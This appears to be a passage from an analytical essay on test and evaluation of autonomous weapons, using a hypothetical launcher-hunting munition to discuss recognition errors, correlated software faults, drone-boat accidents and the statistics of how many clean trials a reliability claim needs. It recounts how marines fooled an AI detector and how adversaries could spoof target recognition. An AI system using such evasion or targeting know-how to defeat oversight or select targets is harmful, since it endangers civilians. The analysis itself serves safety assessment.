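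The confidence figure stayed high because such software typically scores how well an image fits one category it learned in training compared with the others. An image from a strange angle can still fit one category much better than the rest, and so receive a high score, even when that category is wrong. This is a serious problem for the launcher hunter, because raising its attack threshold removes low-scoring matches but leaves these high-scoring mistakes.

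Later accounts have made the trial sound more realistic than it was. A 2026 Military Times article on Ukrainian drones described the 25% figure as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson described a change of sensor data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the trial cannot show which of them lowered the accuracy. It illustrates how a model can fail but is a poor guide to how often models fail, partly because Simpson gave rounded figures in a talk and, in Defense One's account, no count of images.

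It is also five years old, and recognition software has improved since. Progress aboard small drones seems to have been slower. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. Engineers had used a huge collection of data on Chinese vessels to adapt Maven's algorithms for the drones, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributed the disappointing results largely to late deliveries, quarrels between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, problems that more pictures alone would not have solved.

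### An enemy who learns from the weapon

People, unlike the weather, adapt to defeat a weapon. In an experiment for Squad X, a DARPA programme, eight marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that its detector could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day they tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told this story to the writer Paul Scharre for a book, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it.

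This result came from one squad on one day, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the detector exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment, though the published reply gives no figures. Engineers can add boxes and somersaults to the training data, but the next squad will try something else. If the marines had just walked upright again on the seventh day, the detector would probably have passed.

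The same thing would happen to the launcher hunter. Crews who lose launchers will study the wreckage of the munitions, compare notes and try disguises such as farm netting or the cab of a milk lorry. A success rate of 90% in the trials applies to launchers as they looked before the enemy had seen the weapon. The enemy can also cause more false engagements, for instance by fixing drainpipes to civilian lorries so that the munitions waste their warheads and kill the drivers. Testers who tried only to hide launchers would miss that tactic.

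Electronic countermeasures pose the same problem. Ukrainian soldiers found that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Anduril, struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Reuters reported that some of Anduril's drones performed worse in tests and combat than the company's claims of battlefield readiness suggested.

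Email filters also have opponents, but spammers probe them all day, each attempt reveals a new trick to the filter's owners, and a missed message does little harm. An army can hold back its best trick until the first night of a war. The owners of the launcher hunter may then learn about the trick only when launchers survive their attacks.

Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, thinks that AI in a war may need updates within hours or days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he wonders whether each unit should have someone specially qualified to test AI on the spot. That person could run an updated launcher hunter on a set of stored images in a few hours and check whether the update had made it worse at recognising tankers, but nobody could repeat the flight trials in that time. The unit would have to choose between old software that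 the enemy has learned to fool and new software that has been only partly retested.

### What a test range leaves out

Carmakers can test self-driving software on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel, but no responsible tester would let an armed munition search a valley where people live. Testers usually substitute empty vehicles, mannequins and remote-controlled lorries, none of which behaves like a driver who hears a drone and swerves under the trees. They can also fly the munition unarmed over real traffic and record which objects it identifies as targets. But they would have to stop it before the dive, since even an inert munition can kill whoever it hits. The test would therefore omit the last few seconds, when the vehicle is largest in the picture and the software has its best chance to correct a mistake.

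Safety rules also limit what testers can do on an empty range. Engineers can calculate where a shell might land before they fire it, but a munition that steers itself could go anywhere its fuel allows if the software fails. With half an hour of fuel at 100 km/h, the launcher hunter could come down up to 50 km away in any direction, an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. Few ranges are that big, so the range staff would probably insist on a separate radio link that can end the flight. Testers then couldn't jam every frequency to see how the munition behaves, because the safety link has to keep working.

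Safety staff may also stop a test just when it becomes informative. After DARPA's dogfighting software beat a human pilot in simulation, DARPA put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report *Safe and Effective*, many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to switch the software off. The pilots were right to protect themselves, but nobody found out how those manoeuvres would have ended. Similarly, if range staff cut off every launcher hunter that heads for the boundary, the records will contain no boundary violations, but also no evidence that the runtime monitor would have prevented one.

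Simulated tests don't endanger real civilians. The benchmark *REBAR* (2026) puts autonomous agents through simulated missions with bystanders. It generated 215 configurations across 12 levels of ethical difficulty and scored an agent on tasks that included telling civilians from enemies, not marking targets near bystanders, and completing the mission. The agent usually completed its task but failed to reason about how its actions would affect bystanders. It would have scored highly in a trial that measured only mission completion.

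But simulated civilians do what programmers expect civilians to do. If the launcher hunter attacks a simulated school bus, engineers have found a fault worth fixing, but they learn less if it spares every simulated bus, because real buses may look or move differently. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends using data from actual conditions where the risks are especially high. That is sensible, but testers have the fewest ways to follow this advice when the risk is harm to bystanders.

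### After the shot

An internet company can release an update to 1% of its users, watch for complaints and withdraw it the same afternoon. Its early mistakes do little harm, and engineers learn from them what to fix. An early mistake by the launcher hunter kills people, so most of the evidence has to come before its first armed flight, and a low limit on false engagements requires a great deal of it.

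Introducing autonomy in steps would partly solve the problem. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a proposal to treat a weapon like a junior doctor, whose supervisors gradually allow riskier unsupervised work. For the launcher hunter's first few hundred flights, an operator could approve or refuse each dive, and the organisation could count the refusals. That would supply evidence from a real battlefield at much lower risk, although only from places where the video link works. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it stops at this first step and leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, because of the danger to civilians.

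A weapon can also kill faster than anyone can react. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and it was the soldiers' first day with live ammunition. The defence minister told parliament that technicians had only just finished repairing the gun and that the fatal burst lasted an eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Engelbrecht (2008) instead reports in *Software acquitted* that the gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds, which would still be too fast for a bystander to do anything useful.

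Within days of the incident, ITWeb reported that the army was investigating a possible software glitch, although an army spokesman was already assuming a mechanical problem. Jim O'Halloran of the reference publisher Jane's also thought a mechanical failure was more likely, and suggested that a jammed shell might have set off the ammunition beside it. He said it was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

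The board of inquiry also found a mechanical cause, but a different one. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army checked its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten.

The board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the gun lacked its end-stops, which keep it from swinging outside a set arc. The board's finding has better support, since independent engineers examined the gun and the same kind of pin had broken in ten others. Young could still be right about the end-stops, because a gun set swinging by a broken pin could keep swinging if the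 stops were missing.

The accident provides little evidence about how well software chooses targets, but it is a useful warning against testing the software alone. A simple physical stop might have saved nine people, whatever had gone wrong earlier in the system. The board wanted the gun redesigned and put through operational testing again before the army accepted it back.

### The same fault in every copy

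Only ten of the 48 South African guns had sheared pins. Metal parts wear at different speeds, but a software fault would have been in every gun running the same version.

Suppose an army launches 100 launcher-hunting munitions a day and 1% of flights fail. If the failures are independent, the army loses about one munition a day and rarely more than four. If they are all caused by a low winter sun that occurs one day in a hundred, the army loses none for months and then loses all 100 in a day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and a trial that flies 100 munitions on one clear afternoon will not distinguish between them, because every flight takes place in the same conditions.

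The US Navy saw something similar in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats. Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside reports that more than a dozen boats went idle. Crews worked through the night and were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Although stopping is a reasonable response for one boat, so many stopping together created a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

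A shared fault can also ground a fleet. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company had already built several of the aircraft, and flight tests stopped for six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Shared software also makes repairs easier, because one update can correct every aircraft.

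Banks and phone companies also have software faults that affect every copy at once, but they seldom face an adversary who has found such a fault and is waiting for the best time to exploit it.

### Machines that meet each other

If a navy operates ten kinds of autonomous craft, testers have 45 pairs to try, not counting groups of three or different software versions of each craft. Wallin considers it impractical to test every combination and expects that some will always behave in ways nobody anticipated.

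A rule that is sensible for one machine can become dangerous when that machine is beside another. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea from the Californian coast for a Navy test. Manson's book describes the incident in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints. The drone boat's autonomy mode came on, although it was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out at sea. That mode required the drone boat to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the support boat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain put his own vessel in the way. The Navy ended the test early and called in the Coast Guard, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy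 experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the safety lock, and engineers added a physical button to block such commands. The 80-metre rule could have passed any test in open water. It became dangerous only when a tow rope was involved, and people testing the autonomy software would have had no reason to include one in their plan.

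A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a drone boat from a rival manufacturer hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, and a person with direct knowledge told the agency that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software that controlled them.

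One munition that hunts launchers could cause another to misidentify a target without any contact between them. Suppose the first destroys a launcher and a fire engine arrives with its ladder raised. The second munition, still circling, might mistake the ladder for a launch tube. Trials of one munition at a time would never reveal this, because they end when that munition hits.

Interactions with enemy systems are even harder to test, because testers can't get the enemy's software. The enemy is also trying to make the weapon fail, unlike the companies whose machines a self-driving car has to cope with. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that opposing systems could set off a cycle of attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to control.

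### How much the American failures prove

Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. In August 2025, an Anduril interceptor drone had crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The company replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot".

That defence is fair up to a point. A programme that never crashes anything is probably not testing hard enough, and a crash in an empty desert is much better than one in combat. An Air Force colonel, Timothy Helfrich, told Breaking Defense that the response to the YFQ-42A crash validated the decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. But an official could say this after almost any crash. The argument is stronger when the testers were looking for the fault they found. It is weaker for the accident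 in which the towboat captain went into the water, because his test had not yet begun.

Nobody outside these programmes can calculate a failure rate from the stories, because reporters hear about crashes but seldom about uneventful runs. The stories are also mostly about engines, navigation and communications. None of these reports from 2025 and 2026 describes a machine attacking the wrong object. That is unsurprising, because Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the June test, was not yet ready to put live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. The accidents therefore provide almost no evidence about target selection, though they are good evidence that parts which work alone can fail together.

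The Navy has continued its work on autonomous systems while critics press it to improve. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the unclassified version of a 2025 report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems. The GAO called for a better development process, according to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026). *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized drone vessel was on its first deployment by late October.

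### When a weapon is easier to test than an adviser

Some autonomous weapons avoid many of these difficulties. Manson described an argument she had heard for accepting less precise algorithms in a war in the Pacific. Commanders would declare an area of sea a war zone and give merchant ships and small boats time to leave. Software that could detect only that something was there might then be good enough. Large military equipment also changes its appearance less than people do. "A tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving," Root told Scharre, while a person looks different standing, walking or carrying a weapon.

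The numbers support this argument if the sea really is empty. Suppose a version of the launcher hunter attacks warships, and only one neutral vessel per 1,000 square kilometres remains after the warning. A flight over a box of 100 square kilometres would then meet 0.1 neutral vessels on average, whereas the land version passes fifty other vehicles. To stay within one false engagement per thousand flights, the software could wrongly match at most one neutral vessel in a hundred, compared with one vehicle in 50,000 for the land version.

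A short search helps too. If a munition searches for ten minutes just after a patrol aircraft has checked the sea, a boat doing 20 knots can travel only about 6 km in that time. Planners can allow for boats that enter the search area late by having the aircraft check an extra 7 km on every side.

A general decision aid, software that answers a staff's questions or drafts its plans, has no such boundaries. It might get a question about fuel and then one about a ceasefire, and experts may disagree about the right answer to either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an AI agent with a memory is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has deliberately changed it. Introducing such a system also changes who decides what and who talks to whom, and tests of the software alone will not show those effects.

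| | Launcher hunter over farmland | Warship hunter in a cleared box | General decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may meet | About fifty other vehicles per flight | Very few neutral vessels | Any question the staff think of |
| Right answer | The vehicle is a launcher or it is not | The vessel is a listed warship or it is not | Often a matter of opinion |
| How long the test conditions must hold | One flight over changing traffic | Ten minutes | Months, while the software and its users change |
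| When it makes a mistake | Nobody can stop the attack | Nobody can stop the attack | A person may notice and reject the advice |

The last row favours the decision aid. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an Air Force official who oversees a network of about 50 programmes, argues that if the use of an AI system is narrow enough, people still have a fairly good sense of what its results should look like and can check them. A narrow task therefore makes a decision aid safer to use as well as easier to test. It makes the warship hunter only easier to test, because nobody checks its answer before it dives.

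Even a weapon with a narrow task can pick the wrong target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A weapon that hunts warships in a cleared area of sea may still encounter other vessels. Those that remain after a warning will tend to be unusual, such as a lifeboat or a fishing boat with a broken radio, and the software may have been trained on few pictures of them. Friendly ships may stray in, and an enemy who knows about the area can tow a barge of prisoners through it. The case for using the weapon would therefore depend largely on whoever declares the area clear. Testers can at least check that person's work without endangering anyone, by hiding a few small boats in the area and counting how many the patrol aircraft finds.

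## How many tests would be enough?

The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be. If the launcher hunter destroys eight launchers in eight attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds more than 68% of the time, the figure its planners asked for. Testers would need nearly 3,000 flights without a false engagement to be equally confident that false engagements happen on fewer than one flight in a thousand.

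### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a weapon fails each test with probability p, and no test affects another. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad weapon is therefore unlikely to produce a long clean run. Testers who want confidence C that the failure rate is below p need a run so long that a weapon with failure rate p would manage it with probability 1 − C at most. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

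n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, C is 0.95 and p is 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 firings without a failure. For 99.9% reliability at the same confidence, p is 0.001 and they need 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers.

If testers will accept one failure, they add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and find the smallest n that brings the total to 5% or less.

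| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

The 95% describes how often the test would reject a weapon that is too unreliable. A weapon that fails one time in twenty would get through 59 firings without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time. The probability that a weapon is reliable enough once it has passed also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test.

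Demanding a perfect record also rejects good weapons. One with 99% reliability has only a 55% chance of 59 clean firings. Allowing one failure in 93 raises its chance of passing to 76%, but takes 34 more firings. Testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they aim for 59 clean firings, but respond to a single failure by extending the test to 93 and allowing no more failures, a weapon with only 95% reliability will pass 7.5% of the time.

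Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, whereas ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Officials who want to reduce testing should therefore look first at the failure rate they have asked for.

At 500 flights a year, the launcher hunter's 2,995 flights would take six years. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies over 1,900 test missions a year across all its programmes, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force requested. At that rate, testing this one munition would occupy the whole wing for more than a year and a half.

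### Counting vehicles instead of flights

Each flight passes many vehicles, so testers can collect evidence faster by counting vehicles instead of flights. However, the permitted error rate per vehicle is much lower than the rate per flight.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 10,000, and the munition works over busy roads where it scans 200 vehicles per flight, four times as many as its envelope allows. In 500 flights it would scan 100,000 vehicles, so the army should expect ten wrongful attacks, while its limit would allow one every two years.

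To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, testers need 29,956 independent encounters without an error. Even if the weapon passed that test, it could still make almost ten wrongful attacks a year on those busy roads. The assurance case for the launcher hunter sets a stricter limit of one error in 100,000 vehicles, which requires 299,572 encounters without an error. At fifty vehicles per flight, that would take about 6,000 flights, or twelve years.

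A cheaper way is to put the munition's camera and software on reconnaissance drones that are already flying and record what the software would have attacked. Twenty drones making three flights a day and passing fifty vehicles on each flight would supply 300,000 encounters in 100 days. The drones would have to fly at the munition's height, and the recordings would leave out the dive and include the same parked vehicles many times.

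### When 30,000 images are worth ten

The formula assumes that each test is independent of the others. A camera running at thirty frames a second records 29,956 images in under 17 minutes, but that film would not prove an error rate below one in 10,000, because nearly all the frames show the same vehicles in the same light.

Replaying stored images doesn't help either, because a recognition model like the launcher hunter's will normally give the same image the same score every time. Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, as saying that testers can ask a machine-learning algorithm to do the same thing twice and potentially get "two completely different outcomes". The National Academies point out that most AI models are themselves deterministic, and that the variation comes from noisy sensors and changing surroundings. A second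 flight past the same lorry adds a little information, because the light and the angle have changed.

Suppose testers collect 30,000 encounters in 150 flights over ten days. The effective sample size may be close to 30,000 if the software's mistakes depend on something particular to each vehicle, such as a ladder on the roof, but it is only ten if they depend on the day's weather. In that case, ten days without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the weather that causes mistakes occurs on no more than about 26% of days. The effective sample size will usually be somewhere between ten and 30,000, and testers cannot work out where from a record with no errors. They should therefore spread flights over as many days, sites and seasons as they can, even if each flight then passes fewer vehicles.

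The sample also has to resemble the traffic the weapon will meet. Suppose one vehicle in a hundred in the war zone is a mobile crane, and the software mistakes one crane in a hundred for a launcher. Cranes alone would produce an error rate of one in 10,000 vehicles. A representative sample of 30,000 vehicles would include about 300 cranes and would reveal at least one of these mistakes 95% of the time. A sample from a test region with no cranes would not reveal the problem, even if it were ten times larger.

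Testers cannot randomly sample the conditions of a future war. They test in the places and seasons they can reach, and the enemy will choose others if it can. The confidence figure accounts for sampling error but not for testing in the wrong conditions, so the assurance case needs a separate justification for the conditions chosen.

### Ways to need fewer tests

Testers can run fewer tests by targeting the types of vehicle they suspect are difficult. In the crane example, they can photograph 300 cranes directly and learn as much about cranes as they would from 30,000 vehicles taken at random. To estimate the overall error rate, they then weight the error rate for each type of vehicle by its share of the traffic. The method depends on knowing those shares and guessing correctly which types are difficult.

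Designed experiments apply the same idea to conditions. For ten conditions with five settings each, fewer than fifty well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings, such as snow with low sun or netting with smoke. This is a good way to find faults caused by one or two conditions, but it could miss a fault that needs snow, low sun and netting together. Fifty flights without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 6%, and that figure applies to the experiment's mix of conditions, which deliberately includes more rare weather than a normal month.

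Testers can learn more from each flight by recording how close the software came to an error. If the attack threshold is 90 and vehicles that are not targets score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a bell-shaped distribution would put about one in 30,000 of them above the threshold. Testers could make that estimate from a few thousand scores, even if they saw no false matches. But the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution's far tail, where they have almost no data. If the software wrongly gave high scores to some vehicles viewed from unfamiliar angles, the tail would be fatter than a bell curve's, so a low average score is weak evidence of a low error rate.

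Separate tests of components look even more economical. Suppose engineers add a radar to the launcher hunter, and the munition attacks only if both the camera and the radar report a launcher. If the camera is wrong about one vehicle in 1,000 and the radar about one in 100, the two together should be wrong about one in 100,000. Testers could support the two separate figures with 2,995 and 299 clean encounters, about 3,300 in all, compared with 299,572 for the pair. (With 95% confidence in each figure, they can have at least 90% confidence in both.)

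The calculation assumes that the radar does as well on vehicles that have fooled the camera as on any others. It may not, because a long tube on a lorry looks like a launcher to both sensors. To test this directly, testers would have to show the radar 299 vehicles that have already fooled the camera. If one vehicle in 1,000 fools the camera, they would have to show it about 299,000 vehicles to find that many, and the saving in tests would disappear. They could build lookalikes instead, if they can argue that these cover the ways a real vehicle could fool the camera.

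This sort of testing also requires access to the camera's decisions separately from the weapon's, which can be difficult to arrange. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of them from DOT&E, consider many research methods for testing AI inadequate for defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and a separate government organisation tests it.

Evidence from earlier weapons can reduce the number too. Suppose a previous munition made 2,000 clean flights with the same software but a different camera. If testers count each of those as half a flight of the new munition, they need 1,995 more instead of 2,995. If they give full credit, they need 995. Engineers can't tell from the clean record whether a half is right, so they would have to justify it in some other way, for instance by running images from both cameras through the software and comparing the scores.

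Narrowing the operating envelope reduces the number of tests needed without this statistical borrowing. The version that hunts warships in a cleared area of sea is allowed to wrongly match one neutral vessel in a hundred, so it needs only 299 encounters without a false match. The version used over farmland is allowed to wrongly match one vehicle in 50,000 and needs about 150,000. The lower figure assumes that the sea stays nearly empty, which a patrol aircraft can check on the day.

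### Checking the simulator

Simulated flights cost almost nothing, so a developer could run a million and report no false engagements. That would rule out a false engagement rate above about three in a million, but only in simulation. Testers have to check the simulator against live flights before they can say anything about real roads, and the number of live flights then limits how strong a claim they can make.

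Suppose they fly 59 live missions and the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of each one. By the same formula, they can be 95% confident that it would be wrong about fewer than 5% of missions. But the claim is that false engagements happen on fewer than 0.1% of missions, so the simulator could be wrong about every false engagement and still pass this check.

Testers can do better by comparing the steps that lead to the outcome. Each live flight supplies camera images, match scores, positions and turns, and the simulator should reproduce all of them. If simulated tankers at dusk get the same spread of scores as real ones, testers have some reason to trust the simulator about the rare tanker that scores too high. This assumes that the simulator also matches reality in conditions they have not flown. Testers should write down the simulator's predictions before each live flight, since engineers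 who see the result first can adjust the simulator until it agrees. If engineers do adjust it, new flights are needed to check the new version.

Developers usually approach live flight in stages. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a simulator for air-combat software, describes how teams in a DARPA programme began with software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real program flies a simulated aircraft. They then moved to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which adds the real computer, before flying live. Each stage can expose faults that the one before could not. For example, a program may work on a desktop machine but respond too slowly on the aircraft's own processor.

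The National Academies recommend that the Air Force invest in synthetic data and digital twins (detailed computer models of particular sensors and aircraft) to supplement real data where they are scarce or too difficult to collect. This is sensible for finding faults and for retraining. It is weaker support for a claim about a rare error, because the twin would have to be accurate in exactly the situations where nobody has data to check it against.

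### The X-62A and the XQ-58A

In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Even if the five fights are treated as independent trials, they rule out only loss rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence, and all five were against the same pilot.

In December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Agents from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, an official on a related Air Force project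 also considered live flights critical for measuring the differences between simulation and flight.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The flights ended with the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a crewed one. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then had the aircraft fly at each other nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

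This is evidence that an AI agent can fly close to another aircraft without an accident, but it is much weaker evidence about how often accidents would occur. Even if all 21 flights had no safety problems, they would rule out only a rate of such problems above about 13% per flight. The pilots' record during the dogfights may not hold for the whole programme, since Josh Wallin of CNAS says that novel manoeuvres led pilots to switch the software off. Both accounts can be true if the interventions came on other flights. Kohler does not say how many dogfights took place or who won them.

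The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. A research programme should make such changes, and the flights probably taught the engineers more than 21 repetitions would have. But an assurance body could not count all 21 as tests of the final version.

On 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory let AI agents fly an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours. The same algorithms had flown the X-62A the previous December, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie*. They had matured over "millions of hours" of simulation, as well as ground tests and the X-62A flights, according to the laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. If that means at least two million,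 there were more than 600,000 simulated hours for each hour of the sortie.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the sortie proved a multi-layer safety framework and showed an agent solving a tactically relevant problem in the air. The sortie did show that both the framework and the agent could work. But if failures occur at a constant rate, three hours without one rule out only failure rates above about one an hour, so any claim that the agents were reliable would have had to rest almost entirely on simulator results.

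*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat among the things missing from these early X-62A flights. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. Two months later, the Test Pilot School added a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the aircraft into position to intercept the jet.

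Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company calls them successful but does not give the number of attempts. Assuming there were no failures, the failure rate is probably below 10.5% if every intercept counts as an independent trial. If weather and sensor settings stayed the same within each flight, so that only the eight flights count as independent trials, the limit is 31%. The integration was an achievement, but neither figure supports the company's statement that its AI can "effectively and reliably" connect sensor to action.

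The aircraft keeps changing as well. A parallel test in April put another company's agent on the X-62A and tried out stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that users set. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and new data links. An agent that learned to intercept with infrared data will need new tests when it also has radar data.

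By the summer of 2026, an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who could take over by flipping a switch. Engineers had automated the jet's controls and sensors without altering its core software, according to DARPA (2026). More such aircraft will allow more live flights, which are needed for statistical reasons. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, still saw "many hard questions" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights within visual range have become routine and that combat at longer distances comes next. People chose the target beforehand in all these tests, so the tests provide little evidence on how often a weapon like the launcher hunter would pick the wrong one.

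### What an update does to old evidence

If the launcher hunter completes its 2,995 clean flights and its makers then retrain the recognition software on pictures of snow, none of those flights will have tested the new version. Its scores over farmland may also have changed.

According to the National Academies, most current AI models do not learn in the field, so testers have a fixed version to examine. If a model is retrained, testers need to run regression tests, which check that it can still do what it did before. The study also calls for testing each retrained model under both old and new conditions.

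Testers can do much of this cheaply with stored images that the makers have never seen. At thirty images a second, the launcher hunter's software could work through 300,000 in less than three hours. If the old and new versions disagree about 40 of them, people can examine all 40. But testers still need live flights to check whether the new version's performance on images predicts its performance in the air.

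Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass. A test at 95% confidence can have a one-in-twenty chance of passing a version that falls just short of the standard. If a supplier submits twelve such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. Testers can require higher confidence when updates are frequent, but this takes more tests, which are fairly cheap with images and expensive with flights.

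Project Maven's testers caught a faulty update to a fielded model in 2019 or 2020, according to the National Academies. The update did worse than the version it was meant to replace, although all earlier updates had improved the model. The testers tried more data and got the same result. Users needed the update immediately, and the team considered fielding it on the assumption that the tests were at fault, but decided to wait. The vendor turned out to have lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had not tested the new version enough. Engineers retrained the model, and it passed.

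Maven also matched the amount of testing to the breadth and depth of the changes, and later versions usually needed less time. This is reasonable if testers measure a change by what the model does. A developer may call an update minor because it altered only a few settings, even though it changed the model's answers on thousands of images. The number of images on which the old and new versions give different answers would be a better guide than the developer's description.

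Designers can keep some test evidence valid by separating the learned software from the parts that protect people. The X-62A aircraft has a safety system that can disconnect an AI agent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, this system let researchers fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness or safety issues. Tests of the safety system remain valid for the next agent as long as the system and the aircraft stay the same and the new agent cannot defeat the system.

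Similarly, updating the launcher hunter's recognition software would leave most of the evidence about its runtime monitor valid. But the monitor enforces only the search area and time limit, so this evidence does not cover the error that needs the most tests.

### Enough for whom?

The National Academies conclude that how much testing is sufficient "is defined as much by the end-user or operator" as by developers and the responsible test organisation. The amount depends on urgency, risk, the scale of use and how predictable the system has to be. They add that users will always compare an AI system with whatever they had before it.

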